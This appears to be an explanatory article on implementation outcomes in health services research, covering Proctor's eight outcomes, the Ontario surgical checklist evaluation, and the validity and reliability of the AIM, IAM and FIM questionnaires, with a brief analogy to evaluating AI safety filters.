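# Implementation outcomes: measuring whether a method is used separately from whether it works

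## Implementation outcomes and the problem they address

Implementation outcomes are measures of how well people have put a new practice into use, recorded separately from any benefit the practice has. The idea belongs to implementation science, the study of how practices that work in research reach ordinary hospitals, clinics, schools and agencies. Enola Proctor and colleagues gave the term its usual meaning in *Outcomes for implementation research* (2011), which named eight outcomes: acceptability, adoption, appropriateness, feasibility, fidelity, implementation cost, penetration and sustainability. The list is still widely used. A recent guide for epidemiologists, *Practical application of hybrid effectiveness–implementation studies for intervention research*, takes most of its commonly measured outcomes from this list and one other framework.

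The list addresses a familiar problem in health care. A treatment does well in trials, but when health authorities roll it out, patients do no better than before. The treatment may not work outside the trials, or staff may never have delivered it properly. It matters which explanation is right, because the first is a reason to drop the treatment and the second is a reason to deliver it properly.

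### Surgical checklists in Ontario

In 2009 a study of the World Health Organization's 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist reported that complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%, after hospitals introduced it. Hospitals around the world took it up quickly. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of surgery before the change with three months after it, covering 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures. The adjusted risk of death, in hospital or within 30 days of surgery, went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The adjusted risk of complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

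Ontario's hospitals reported province-wide compliance with the checklist that never fell below 98% after June 2010. But the hospitals were reporting on themselves, and the province did not require formal team training before the reporting began. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff completed a mandatory checklist in full for only 39% of operations. In an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health thought the likely reason for the Ontario result was that the checklist "was not actually used". He cited British observations that put compliance at 55% for checklists before surgery and 9% for those after it.

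There were also reasons to doubt that the checklist itself worked. The 2009 study compared outcomes before and after the checklist was introduced, with no control group, and staff who know that researchers are watching may work more carefully for that reason alone. Most of the other studies with large effects had added team training or a much longer set of checklists. When Urbach and colleagues wrote, no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked. A later randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals found that complications fell from 19.9% to 12.4%, which makes it unlikely that the checklist has no effect but does not establish what happened in Ontario.

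The Ontario death rates can't settle the question either. If patients whose surgical teams use the checklist properly resemble the rest, the fall in deaths across a province is roughly the fall among those patients multiplied by their share of all patients. Taken at face value, Ontario's change is a relative drop of about 8%. A checklist that cut deaths by 47%, as in the 2009 study, would produce that drop if teams used it properly in 18% of operations. A checklist that cut deaths by 8% would produce the same drop if teams used it properly every time. Telling these two cases apart requires measuring how often teams use the checklist properly.

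Proctor and colleagues call it an intervention failure when staff use the intervention (the treatment, practice or tool) properly but it does not work in the new setting. They call it an implementation failure when staff do not use an intervention that could have worked, or use it wrongly.

### Earlier statements of the idea

Evaluators of social programmes had faced the same difficulty decades earlier. Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a missed effect a type II error. Evaluators added a type III error, which is blaming a programme for poor results when nobody had delivered it as planned. Hasson (2010), in *Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions*, takes the point from Dobson and Cook's 1980 study of a programme for ex-offenders, where only one participant in twenty had received the programme that the study described.

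Rezmovic (1984), in *Assessing Treatment Implementation Amid the Slings and Arrows of Reality*, gives a fuller account of what is probably the same experiment, which ran in Chicago from 1977 to 1979. Of the four programmes it compared, two used volunteer counsellors, one used ex-offenders as counsellors, and one offered only employment counselling and referrals. The evaluators found no significant differences among them. When they later examined delivery, they found that the programmes had no formal structure, volunteers had no set schedule for meeting clients, and the agencies had no controls to ensure that meetings took place. The evaluators had not been able to observe or record the sessions, but they calculated that only 5% of the experimental group had spent at least five hours a month with a counsellor. The null result therefore provided almost no evidence about whether regular counselling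 helps ex-offenders.

Management researchers drew a similar distinction. Klein and Sorra (1996), in *The challenge of innovation implementation*, defined implementation effectiveness as the consistency and quality with which the intended members of an organisation use an innovation. *The meaning and measurement of implementation climate* describes innovation effectiveness, the other half of their model, as the benefits that the organisation gets from using the innovation. Consistent use does not guarantee these benefits, but an organisation can hardly get them if its members do not use the innovation.

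In *Innovation Implementation*, Klein and Knight (2005) use the example of an exercise machine. Buying it is adoption, and using it regularly and skillfully is implementation. An owner who never uses the machine can't learn from it whether it works. Klein and Knight report estimates that about half or more of attempts to implement major technological and administrative changes fail. They also observe that a new practice usually lowers performance at first, because training and support take time and money. An early evaluation can therefore make a practice look ineffective even if it would have improved performance later. Leape raised this concern about Ontario, doubting that even full use of the checklist would have shown an effect within three months.

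### The 2011 model

By 2011, researchers had long distinguished whether a method is used from whether it works, but they had no agreed way to describe use. Some studies judged implementation by whether patients got better, others by whether staff changed their behaviour, and different authors used the same word for different things. "Use" also covers several facts about a method that can vary independently. A clinic might take up a therapy and deliver it exactly as the manual prescribes, but offer it to only one in twenty eligible patients.

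Proctor and colleagues defined implementation outcomes as the effects of deliberate efforts to put a new treatment, practice or service into use. The efforts themselves, such as training, reminders or a mandate, are implementation strategies. The model places implementation outcomes before two other kinds of result:

- **Service outcomes** describe the quality of the care delivered. The authors took these from six aims that the US Institute of Medicine had set for health care: that it be safe, effective, patient-centred, timely, efficient and equitable.
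- **Client outcomes** are changes in the people the care is for, such as their health and well-being.

In the surgical case, the share of operations in which the team completed the checklist would be an implementation outcome. Whether patients received their antibiotics on time would be a service outcome, and deaths and complications would be client outcomes. The authors proposed this order as a working model and said its links needed testing. For instance, they treated it as a hypothesis that patients as a whole benefit more as a treatment reaches more of them, although one would expect this to be true.

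They gave implementation outcomes three functions. First, the outcomes indicate success, so a hospital can judge its effort to introduce a practice by whether staff now use it. Second, the outcomes are early indicators of the process, since staff opinion of a new therapy may shift months before anyone can count how many patients receive it. Third, these are intermediate outcomes between the effort and any benefit to patients. They argued that good implementation is necessary for later improvements, because a treatment that staff implement badly will not be effective. Good implementation is not sufficient, however, since a useless treatment does not help patients even when it is delivered perfectly.

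To stimulate debate, they also suggested judging an intervention's prospects by its effectiveness and its implementation outcomes together. A highly effective treatment that is expensive, only mildly acceptable to the people involved and hard to keep going might well do less good than a moderately effective one that is cheap and welcome, with training already in place to spread it among providers. An administrator who looked only at trial results would choose the more effective treatment.

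### How the authors made the list, and what is on it

Proctor and colleagues convened a working group of implementation researchers, which arrived at the eight outcomes through reading and discussion. A doctoral student searched medical, nursing and psychological databases for each outcome's name and its synonyms, and the group also looked at descriptions of funded mental health studies. The group then met repeatedly to compare how different authors used the terms. This was a narrative review, which relies on the reviewers' judgement and has no fixed rules for including or weighing studies. The material came mainly from health and the behavioural sciences, with a focus on mental health.

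When the literature or their own research suggested that two terms might differ, the group tended to keep both. That is a sensible way to build a vocabulary, but it is weak evidence that there are exactly eight separate outcomes to measure. The group called the taxonomy heuristic, said it probably held only the "more obvious" outcomes, and proposed merging any two outcomes that later research showed always occurred together.

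The table gives a short definition of each outcome, the level at which the authors expected researchers to measure it, and the rollout stage at which they thought it would matter most. "Provider" means the person who delivers the intervention, such as a nurse or therapist.

| Outcome | Definition | Usual level of analysis | Stage at which it matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | How agreeable or satisfactory people find the intervention | Individual provider or client | Early for adoption, throughout for penetration, late for sustainability |
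| Adoption | The intention, decision or first action to try the intervention | Individual provider; organisation | Early to middle |
| Appropriateness | How well people think the intervention fits the setting, the users or the problem | Individual provider or client; organisation | Early, before adoption |
| Feasibility | How far a given setting can successfully carry out the intervention | Individual provider; organisation | Early, during adoption |
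| Fidelity | How closely delivery matches what the developers intended | Individual provider | Early to middle |
| Implementation cost | What the effort to put the intervention into use costs | Provider or providing institution | Early for adoption and feasibility, middle for penetration, late for sustainability |
| Penetration | The share of eligible people who get the intervention, or of expected providers who deliver it | Organisation | Middle to late |
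| Sustainability | How far the intervention becomes a lasting part of normal operations | Administrators; organisation | Late |

### Referent and level of analysis

Proctor and colleagues asked researchers reporting any of these outcomes to state what each figure is about and whom it describes, because a figure means little to a reader who doesn't know both.

The referent is the thing a rating concerns, which may be the intervention, the strategy for introducing it, or a whole programme of changes. Suppose an agency wants its social workers to use a new form of counselling and sends a facilitator to coach them. *We start where we are*, a study of how researchers assess implementation strategies, uses a case like this to distinguish the social worker's fidelity to the counselling method from the facilitator's fidelity to the coaching techniques. A report that "fidelity was high" could mean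 either, and excellent coaching can occur alongside poor counselling. Lengnick-Hall, Gerke and colleagues (2022) found this ambiguity in published research. Their paper, *Six practical recommendations for improved implementation outcomes reporting*, drew on a review of 358 studies that cite the 2011 paper. In one, which compared ways of training staff, they could not tell whether "fidelity" referred to the training, to the improvement method that the training was meant to support, or to both.

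The level of analysis is the unit that the outcome describes, whether a person, a team, an organisation or a wider system. The Dutch hospital with the mandatory checklist had fully adopted it at the level of the organisation, since it had introduced the checklist, but staff completed it in full in 39% of operations. Data can also be collected at one level and reported at another. In Ontario a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether the team had completed the checklist for each operation, and the ministry then published compliance by hospital. Each hospital's percentage therefore depended on many separate judgements by the people who filled in the forms.

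The same question arises for AI safety methods, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Researchers usually judge these methods by their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). If a method scores well but harmful behaviour continues after AI companies say they have adopted it, the score doesn't show whether the method fails outside the test or whether the companies apply it badly, or to only a small part of what their models do.

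## Acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility

Three of the eight outcomes concern how well an intervention suits the people and organisations that would use it. In full, the 2011 definitions by Proctor and colleagues are:

- **Acceptability** is how far people with a stake in the effort find the intervention "agreeable, palatable, or satisfactory".
- **Appropriateness** means the intervention's "perceived fit, relevance, or compatibility" with a particular setting, provider or client, or how well people think it suits the problem at hand.
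- **Feasibility** is the extent to which a given agency or setting can successfully use the intervention or carry it out.

Stakeholders include administrators, funders, providers and clients, who may well disagree. When the definitions appeared, researchers were using the three terms interchangeably, or measuring all three together under headings such as attitudes or satisfaction.

Acceptability and appropriateness are perceptions by definition, but feasibility isn't. A therapist can hardly be mistaken about whether she finds a treatment agreeable, but she can easily be mistaken about whether her clinic has time to deliver it. Researchers who measure feasibility by asking staff are therefore collecting opinions that may be wrong.

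### What the intervention has to fit

Weiner, Lewis and colleagues (2017) distinguished acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility more clearly when they wrote a short questionnaire for each in *Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures*. They treat all three as judgements of fit and distinguish them by what the intervention has to fit.

Therapists judge acceptability by a personal criterion, which is whether a therapy suits them. Two therapists can disagree about whether the same therapy is acceptable because they have different needs, preferences or expectations. They judge appropriateness by a technical or social criterion. The technical criterion is whether the therapy would achieve its purpose with the patients the clinic sees. The social criterion is whether it is consistent with the norms that govern their work, such as the clinic's mission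 or its philosophy of treatment. Feasibility is a practical matter of whether the clinic can deliver the therapy fairly easily with the time, money and effort it has, and in present circumstances, which can include bad timing or a lack of political will.

Weiner and colleagues also predicted which factors should affect each rating more than the other two. Acceptability should depend most on how open people are to new things, and on whether they can try the intervention on a small scale and back out. Appropriateness should depend most on professional values and on how well the intervention seems to meet patients' needs. Feasibility should depend most on cost, time and how complicated the intervention is. *Implementation capital*, a 2019 paper that draws on the theory of how innovations spread, associates ease of use with acceptability, whereas Weiner and colleagues associate it with feasibility.

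### Where the three come apart

Proctor and colleagues kept acceptability and appropriateness separate because a provider can think a treatment appropriate and still not accept it. Their example is a treatment that suits a condition but has a rigid protocol that the provider dislikes. They also separated appropriateness from feasibility, because a programme may match an agency's mission but need money or training that the agency doesn't have.

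An intervention can also be acceptable and feasible but a poor fit for the problem. Suppose a clinic for people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder offers a weekly relaxation class. Clients enjoy it, therapists like running it and the clinic has a free room, but the therapists doubt that it does much for the disorder. The class would score very well on a survey that covered only whether people liked it and could run it.

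Appropriateness covers how well a programme fits the needs it addresses and how well it fits the setting, and these can differ. Proctor and colleagues mention programmes that place mental health services in schools. A school counsellor might think that such a programme is just what troubled pupils need but fits poorly with the purpose of a school. A single score for appropriateness would average those two opinions. Proctor and colleagues valued the concept partly because it can capture staff resistance to a new programme that they feel lies outside their role or skills.

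Fehlberg, Stark and colleagues (2024), in *Blurring the lines*, looked for these distinctions among staff delivering a real service. An Australian programme offered rapid genomic testing to infants and children in intensive care who doctors suspected had a genetic condition. Some months after the diagnostic result, it also offered families further analysis of the same data, for example to see whether the parents carried other genetic diseases. The researchers surveyed clinical geneticists and genetic counsellors about this extra service and interviewed 14 of them. Some of them found the service acceptable and appropriate to their role, but their department did not regard it as core business and so did not provide the resources. At the level of the individual clinician, the service was appropriate but not feasible, while at the level of the department its appropriateness was also in question,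 because "not core business" is a judgement that the service fits poorly.

### Facts that lower more than one rating

The ratings often fall together because one feature of the intervention fails several criteria. Weiner and colleagues give the example of a mandatory practice, which a provider may find unacceptable because it undercuts her clinical autonomy, and inappropriate because it conflicts with her organisation's approach to treatment. Similarly, she may find a standardised practice inappropriate because it can't meet patients' varied needs, and infeasible because her organisation lacks the staff for it. Together with the example of the disliked protocol, this means that rigidity alone could lower all three ratings.

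The remedy depends on which objection people have. More staff would ease the workload but wouldn't help a therapist who resents losing her discretion. Evaluators can't tell which objection caused a low score unless they also ask for reasons.

In the genomic testing study, clinicians weighed the benefit of the extra analysis against the time it took and the existing services they would have to cut back. This affected how feasible, appropriate and acceptable they thought the analysis was. Some also worried that only well-resourced services would be able to offer it, which made it seem less appropriate and less acceptable to them. The interviewer had read out a definition of each concept before asking about it, but the clinicians' answers still mixed the concepts together, and one clinician said that the three overlap like a Venn diagram. Clear definitions evidently don't guarantee that people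 will form three separate opinions. However, Fehlberg and colleagues studied a single complicated service, and most of their interviewees were genetic counsellors, so the overlap may be smaller for something simpler.

### Satisfaction, and ratings before and after use

Acceptability is narrower than satisfaction with a service. It concerns a particular treatment or set of treatments, whereas a satisfaction survey typically covers the whole experience, including waiting times, scheduling and the state of the office. A patient may like her therapy but be dissatisfied with a clinic that keeps her waiting for an hour.

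Sekhon, Cartwright and Francis (2017), in *Acceptability of healthcare interventions*, add that people can only be satisfied with something they have experienced, but can judge from a description whether a treatment would be acceptable to them. The paper calls this anticipated acceptability and distinguishes it from experienced acceptability, which people judge during or after treatment. The two can differ at the same moment. For example, a patient halfway through a demanding treatment may have found it hard so far but expect the rest to be fine.

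Ratings may change with use for several reasons. Early ratings are based on a description or a training session, which may leave out the paperwork or understate the benefits. Practice also makes a task easier, and clinicians in the genomic testing study said they felt more able to offer the extra analysis, and saw more value in it, as they gained experience with it. Ratings can also change because different people are answering. If staff who dislike an intervention stop using it or leave, a later survey of those who remain would show higher ratings even if nobody had changed their mind.

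In that study the average ratings hardly changed. On a five-point scale, acceptability went from 3.55 before the service began to 3.56 near its end, appropriateness from 3.35 to 3.48 and feasibility from 3.30 to 3.32. Some clinicians may still have come to view the service more favorably and others less so. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not match each person's answers, and the number of eligible clinicians had dropped from 98 to 77.

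Reilly, Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing, Contrasting, and Integrating Dissemination and Implementation Outcomes*, propose that early and late ratings are useful for different purposes. Opinions before use should influence whether organisations adopt an intervention and whether clients agree to take part. Opinions formed through experience should influence how faithfully staff deliver it and whether the organisation keeps it going. The paper suggests changing questionnaire wording to match, from "this intervention seems doable" to "this intervention was doable". These are hypotheses, but they give researchers good reason to report when people gave their ratings.

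### Sekhon's seven components of acceptability

Sekhon and colleagues first examined 43 systematic reviews, published between 2000 and 2016, that assessed the acceptability of health care interventions. None of the reviews explicitly defined the term. In 23 of them, the only evidence of acceptability was behaviour, such as dropout rates. Dropping out is ambiguous because a patient may leave because she dislikes the treatment or because she feels better and no longer needs it. Nor did any review specify how many dropouts would make a treatment unacceptable.

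The Theoretical Framework of Acceptability groups what these reviews had measured and adds concepts from health psychology. It has seven components. The last column of the table below shows which 2011 outcome each component most resembles by Weiner and colleagues' criteria.

| Component | Meaning | Closest 2011 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Affective attitude | How a person feels about taking part | Acceptability |
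| Burden | How much effort taking part seems to require | Feasibility |
| Ethicality | How well the intervention fits the person's values | Acceptability or appropriateness |
| Intervention coherence | How well the person understands the intervention and how it works | None |
| Opportunity costs | What the person must give up in order to take part | Feasibility |
| Perceived effectiveness | How likely the intervention seems to achieve its purpose | Appropriateness |
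| Self-efficacy | The person's confidence that they can do what taking part requires | Feasibility |

The framework's main advantage is that it helps explain a low rating. A better explanation may be enough for therapists who object to a new therapy because they don't see how it is supposed to work, but it won't be enough for those who object because each session takes time from other clients. The framework applies to people who receive an intervention as well as those who deliver it. For example, *Acceptability of a community health worker-led health literacy intervention* used it to study the views of community health workers, nurses and patients in Harare.

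Sekhon and colleagues' broad concept of acceptability is a drawback for anyone who wants to keep the distinctions that Proctor's group drew in 2011. It is defined as the extent to which people consider an intervention "appropriate", so it includes appropriateness, which Proctor's group treated as a separate outcome. Of its components, only affective attitude corresponds closely to what Weiner and colleagues' acceptability questionnaire asks about, according to Fehlberg and colleagues, who also note that burden overlaps with the questions on feasibility. A study that measured acceptability in Sekhon's sense and feasibility in Weiner's would therefore count the same complaint about workload twice. *mHealth Intervention to Promote Nonexercise Physical Activity*, a 2026 study of patients with diabetes, similarly reports that its planned measures of acceptability (usefulness, ease of use, credibility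 and satisfaction) overlapped considerably with adoption, appropriateness and feasibility.

Fehlberg and colleagues suggest that the overlap might let researchers use fewer surveys. Most of Sekhon's components came up in their interviews, and they propose testing whether a single rating of acceptability, understood this broadly, could replace all three ratings. But a single rating would make cases like the popular relaxation class harder to see, unless researchers reported perceived effectiveness separately.

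### Outcomes or predictors?

Researchers also disagree about whether to call these three ratings implementation outcomes, though they largely agree about the order of events. Proctor and colleagues, who do call them outcomes, expected acceptability to affect adoption, penetration and sustainability.

Reilly and colleagues compared the 2011 list with RE-AIM, an older framework whose name stands for reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance. They defined implementation as the process of delivering an intervention according to its protocol or principles, and dissemination as actively spreading it to an intended audience. Adoption and fidelity fit these definitions, but acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility do not, because they describe conditions that must be in place beforehand. For example, people must find an intervention acceptable before they will adopt it.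 Reilly and colleagues therefore called measurements of these three "antecedent assessments". They conceded that including such measurements in a list of outcomes starts to turn the list into a theory of why implementation succeeds, and a partial one, since it leaves out other possible causes.

Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptualizing outcomes for use with the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR)*, adopted the same term. The paper proposes an addendum on outcomes to the CFIR, a widely used list of conditions that help or hinder implementation. It defines implementation outcomes as the success or failure of implementation, that is, whether people decide to use an intervention, deliver it and continue to deliver it. A high acceptability rating may help predict these outcomes, but it isn't one of them.

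The addendum is less strict than this suggests, because it also recognises "anticipated" outcomes, such as the likelihood that staff will deliver an intervention, and allows researchers to assess them through people's perceptions. A manager's forecast that her staff will deliver a therapy can therefore count as an anticipated implementation outcome, while her opinion that they could deliver it counts only as an antecedent assessment. The distinction is real, but neither statement shows that anyone has delivered the therapy.

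Aaron Lyon and Eric Bruns count acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility as implementation outcomes. They class these three as perceptual, and adoption, fidelity and penetration as behavioural. Proctor, Bunger and colleagues (2023), in a *Correction* to their review of later research, trace this division to a 2019 article in JAMA Psychiatry on redesigning therapies around the people who use them. Lyon, Munson and colleagues (2019) explain the reasons for such redesign in *Use of Human-Centered Design to Improve Implementation of Evidence-Based Psychotherapies*. Many therapies take months to learn and fit badly into a clinician's day, yet most implementation research tries to change the clinic rather than the therapy. When a team simplifies a therapy, a change in clinicians' opinion of it is an early result of the team's work, so it makes sense to call it an outcome.

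Under the 2011 definition of implementation outcomes, as effects of deliberate efforts to put an intervention into use, both sides may be right about different studies. If an agency surveys its therapists before it has done anything to introduce a therapy, their ratings can't be an effect of its efforts and are at best a predictor. If the agency then trains a randomly chosen half of them, and that half rate the therapy as more feasible than the others do, the difference is an effect of the training and so an outcome under that definition. Their ratings may also predict whether they go on to use the therapy.

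No client has received the therapy in either case. A study that reports only these ratings has not measured implementation under the addendum, though under Lyon and Bruns's division it may have reported an implementation outcome, but only a perceptual one. Even if Ontario's health ministry had found that surgeons liked the surgical checklist, it would not have known how many operations they used it in.

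The view that the ratings are mainly predictors needs evidence that they predict something. Weiner and colleagues hypothesized a link with adoption in their 2017 paper but did not test it. In 2024, Fehlberg and colleagues still found little evidence connecting the ratings to actual adoption.

How researchers measure each outcome also matters, because its name is a poor guide to whether anyone used the intervention. *Use of implementation mapping* describes a Utah trial of non-drug treatments for pain. The trial measures acceptability by the percentage of patients who agree to take part when asked, and feasibility by the percentage of sessions that patients complete. Both are behaviour, and completed sessions are direct evidence that patients received the treatment. But a researcher who defines acceptability as agreeing to take part can't then use it to explain why people agree. Sekhon and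 colleagues similarly left intention out of their framework so that they could ask whether acceptability predicts intention. Conversely, *Evaluation of the implementation of a mobility plan in a geriatric clinic*, a 2026 Swiss study, defines adoption, one of its outcomes, as the intention to use the plan, which staff could have without ever using it.

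## Questionnaires for acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility

Researchers often collect these three ratings with questionnaires that Weiner and colleagues published in 2017: the AIM (Acceptability of Intervention Measure), the IAM (Intervention Appropriateness Measure) and the FIM (Feasibility of Intervention Measure). Fehlberg and colleagues report that the medical index PubMed listed more than 600 citations of these questionnaires by April 2024.

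Each questionnaire has four statements, and the researcher inserts the name of the intervention into each one. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), and their score is the mean of the four ratings. The table shows how a hypothetical nurse might rate a new checklist for handing over patients between shifts.

| Questionnaire | Statements about the checklist | Her answers | Score |
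|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | It meets my approval; it is appealing to me; I like it; I welcome it | 4, 3, 4, 4 | 3.75 |
| IAM | It seems fitting; suitable; applicable; like a good match | 5, 4, 4, 5 | 4.50 |
| FIM | It seems implementable; possible; doable; easy to use | 3, 4, 3, 2 | 3.00 |

This nurse thinks the checklist suits her ward, and she mostly likes it. Her feasibility score is neutral, although she agrees that the checklist is possible, because the score also includes other answers, and she does not agree that it is easy to use. Some researchers add up the answers instead of averaging them, which would give her totals of 15 for acceptability, 18 for appropriateness and 12 for feasibility, each on a scale from 4 to 20.

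The statements are deliberately general, with no mention of a purpose, patient group or workplace. Researchers may add one of these details to the appropriateness statements, according to the instructions in *Additional File 3. Final version of the Acceptability of Intervention Measure (AIM)*, which contains all three questionnaires. A school counsellor could then rate how appropriate a mental health programme is for her pupils and, separately, for her school. Under the same instructions, researchers should check how well the questionnaires perform each time they use or change them. The questionnaires are free, need no training to administer or score, and take less than five minutes each.

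### How Weiner and colleagues tested them

A questionnaire is reliable if its scores are consistent across its statements and over time, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Discriminant validity, the ability to separate one concept from another, matters especially here because earlier questionnaires often used similar questions for supposedly different concepts. Weiner and colleagues wrote 31 candidate statements and ran three studies to select and test them.

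In the first study, 36 implementation researchers and 27 mental health professionals read definitions of the three concepts and sorted the statements among them, rating their confidence in each choice. The judges matched 25 of the statements to the intended concept clearly enough to pass a statistical test. The result was unclear for five others, including the statement that a practice "will do". The judges tended to place the remaining statement, that a practice "seems reasonable", under acceptability or feasibility, although Weiner and colleagues had written it to measure appropriateness.

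The judges could see the definitions while they sorted. The study therefore supports the choice of words, but it can't show that staff who have never read the definitions hold three separate opinions about a new practice.

For the second study, Weiner and colleagues emailed 2,000 members of an American association of mental health counsellors, and 326 took part. Each read a vignette in which a therapist tells a colleague what she thinks about adopting measurement-based care, which means tracking clients' progress with regular brief questionnaires. The vignettes varied in, for example, whether she could try the practice on a small scale, whether it met her clients' needs and how complicated it was. The counsellors then answered as they thought the therapist would, rather than giving their own views.

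Weiner and colleagues analysed the answers in two ways:

- **Cronbach's alpha** measures how consistently people answer the statements within one scale, with values near 1 meaning high consistency. After the researchers dropped the weakest statement from each scale, alpha was 0.85 for acceptability, 0.91 for appropriateness and 0.89 for feasibility.
- **Factor analysis** tests whether a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, could explain the correlations among many answers. On an index of misfit where the researchers wanted 0.08 or less, a model with three factors scored 0.08. A model that merged acceptability and appropriateness scored 0.13, and a model with a single factor scored 0.20.

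The statements within each scale are close to synonyms, so the high alphas are unsurprising. Someone who finds a practice "fitting" will usually agree that it is "suitable". The factor analysis is better evidence that the scales measure different things, but a mistake in the design weakens it.

Each of the three concepts could be high or low, which made eight possible stories, but the researchers mistakenly used only six. They left out the story in which the therapist found the practice acceptable and feasible but inappropriate, and the one in which she found it appropriate but neither acceptable nor feasible. In four of the remaining six, acceptability and appropriateness were both high or both low, so counsellors had few chances to distinguish between them.

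Overall, the correlation between acceptability and appropriateness was 0.77. Weiner and colleagues think it would probably have been lower with all eight stories, since it was 0.81 in the four stories where the two concepts were both high or both low and 0.36 in the two where they differed. Even 0.36 is higher than one would hope. One of those two stories made acceptability high and appropriateness low and the other did the reverse, so counsellors who separated the concepts cleanly would have produced a negative correlation across the two. Weiner and colleagues called the discriminant validity of these scales "uncertain".

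The feasibility scale did better than the other two. Changing the feasibility details in the story accounted for 31% of the variation in feasibility scores, while changing the other details accounted for almost none. The appropriateness details accounted for 17% of the variation in appropriateness scores, and the acceptability details for 6% of the variation in acceptability scores. However, the missing stories may have inflated the feasibility result. Acceptability and feasibility were both high or both low in only two of the six stories, which would tend to make those two scales look more distinct than they would with all eight.

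### How stable the scores are

In the third study, 192 of the counsellors answered again, typically about seven weeks after the first survey. Of these, 97 read the opposite of their original story, and their scores moved in the expected direction. Compared with counsellors who read a low story both times, those who switched from a low story to a high one raised their scores by 0.7 to 0.9 of a point. The scales can therefore detect a large change in what people are told about a practice.

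The other 95 read the same story again, so their scores should have stayed about the same. Weiner and colleagues calculated the correlation between each person's two scores and then corrected it for measurement error, the random variation that lowers any correlation between imperfect scales:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(alpha in the first survey × alpha in the second survey)

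The paper gives only the corrected correlations, but the observed ones can be estimated by reversing the formula. For acceptability, the square root of 0.85 × 0.83 is 0.84, so a corrected correlation of 0.80 implies an observed correlation of about 0.67 (0.80 × 0.84).

| Scale | Alpha, first survey | Alpha, second survey | Corrected retest correlation | Observed correlation (recovered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
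| AIM | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| IAM | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| FIM | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Weiner and colleagues required a corrected correlation above 0.70, and all three scales met that threshold. This standard correction estimates how stable the scores would be if the scales had no random error. But a clinic that surveys its staff gets scores that include the error, so the observed correlations matter more in practice, and two of them are below 0.70.

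Later papers often make the scales look more stable than this by reporting the alphas from the second survey (0.83, 0.87 and 0.88) as if they were the retest correlations. *The impact of inter-organizational alignment (IOA) on implementation outcomes*, a study protocol from 2018, does this for acceptability and appropriateness, and *Mental health and wellbeing coordinators in primary schools*, another protocol, does it for all three scales. The mistake is easy to make because the original paper introduces these figures as alphas from "the test-retest reliability survey". It makes no difference for feasibility, where the two figures are the same, but it makes appropriateness, the least stable scale, look about as stable as feasibility.

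*Translation, cross-cultural adaptation and measurement properties of three implementation measures into Brazilian-Portuguese* (Fioratti, Santos and colleagues, 2023) contains the same slip, but its own retest is useful. Patients who had taken part in a largely online physiotherapy programme completed translated versions of the scales, and 67 of them answered again one to two weeks later. On a related measure, agreement between the two rounds was 0.65 for acceptability, 0.62 for appropriateness and 0.79 for feasibility. These results are close to the uncorrected figures for the American counsellors.

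Fioratti and colleagues also calculated how much one person's score must change before the change is likely to be more than measurement error. For appropriateness, it was 5.1 points on the total, or almost 1.3 points on the 1 to 5 scale. If the invented nurse's appropriateness score fell from 4.50 to 3.50, her manager could not be confident that she had changed her mind. Measurement error affects averages across many people less, so the scales are better suited to tracking a group than an individual.

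### "Promising" or "poor"?

Weiner and colleagues concluded that the three scales had "promising" measurement properties, but the Implementation Outcome Repository, an online catalogue of such instruments, rates each of them "poor" for both reliability and validity. Its ratings come from a systematic review by Khadjesari, Boufkhed and colleagues (2020), *Implementation outcome instruments for use in physical healthcare settings*.

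These grades are harsher than they need to be because the reviewers' checklist covers several aspects of reliability and validity, and the overall grade for each is the lowest that any aspect receives. Khadjesari and colleagues acknowledge that this penalises researchers who run more tests, since each test is another chance of a low mark. The review also lists the scales' ability to detect change as "not assessed", although Weiner and colleagues had tested it on 97 counsellors.

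Each of the three scales scored 8 out of 22 on a second checklist, which rates the statistical evidence for an instrument. This is a low score, but only one of the 65 scales in the review scored higher. The reviewers had developed this checklist themselves and were still evaluating it. Together, the ratings suggest that the AIM, IAM and FIM are among the better-tested instruments in a field where most have had little testing.

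The counsellors in the second and third studies were interpreting a fictional therapist, a limitation of the original evidence that neither verdict reflects. Real staff have their own opinions, and nobody has designed the interventions they rate to be acceptable but inappropriate. Studies of real interventions are therefore a better guide to how the scales perform in practice.

### Overlap in real use

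Fehlberg and colleagues gave all three scales to clinicians in the Australian genomic testing programme. Of these clinicians, 53 answered before the extra service began and 40 answered near its end. The correlations among the scales ranged from 0.54 to 0.78 according to the paper's abstract, but from 0.52 to 0.81 according to the main text. The main text is probably right, because it identifies 0.52 as the correlation between acceptability and feasibility in the later survey.

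That correlation had been 0.65 in the earlier survey. The correlation between appropriateness and feasibility also fell, from 0.73 to 0.59. Fehlberg and colleagues suggest that clinicians learned to distinguish whether the service suited their setting from whether it was easy to provide. With so few respondents, though, drops of this size could easily be due to chance. Acceptability and appropriateness remained strongly correlated throughout. The 0.81 must be their correlation, since the text accounts for the other pairs. Counsellors also had trouble separating these two in 2017.

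The Brazilian results suggest that appropriateness can also be hard to distinguish from feasibility. Two of the four appropriateness statements, that the treatment seemed "applicable" and "like a good match", correlated more strongly with three of the feasibility statements (0.81 to 0.88) than with the other two appropriateness statements (0.66 to 0.75). Fioratti and colleagues had predicted that the scales would correlate and took high correlations as a sign of validity. High correlations do suggest that the scales measure related things, but they are also evidence against the scales measuring separate things.

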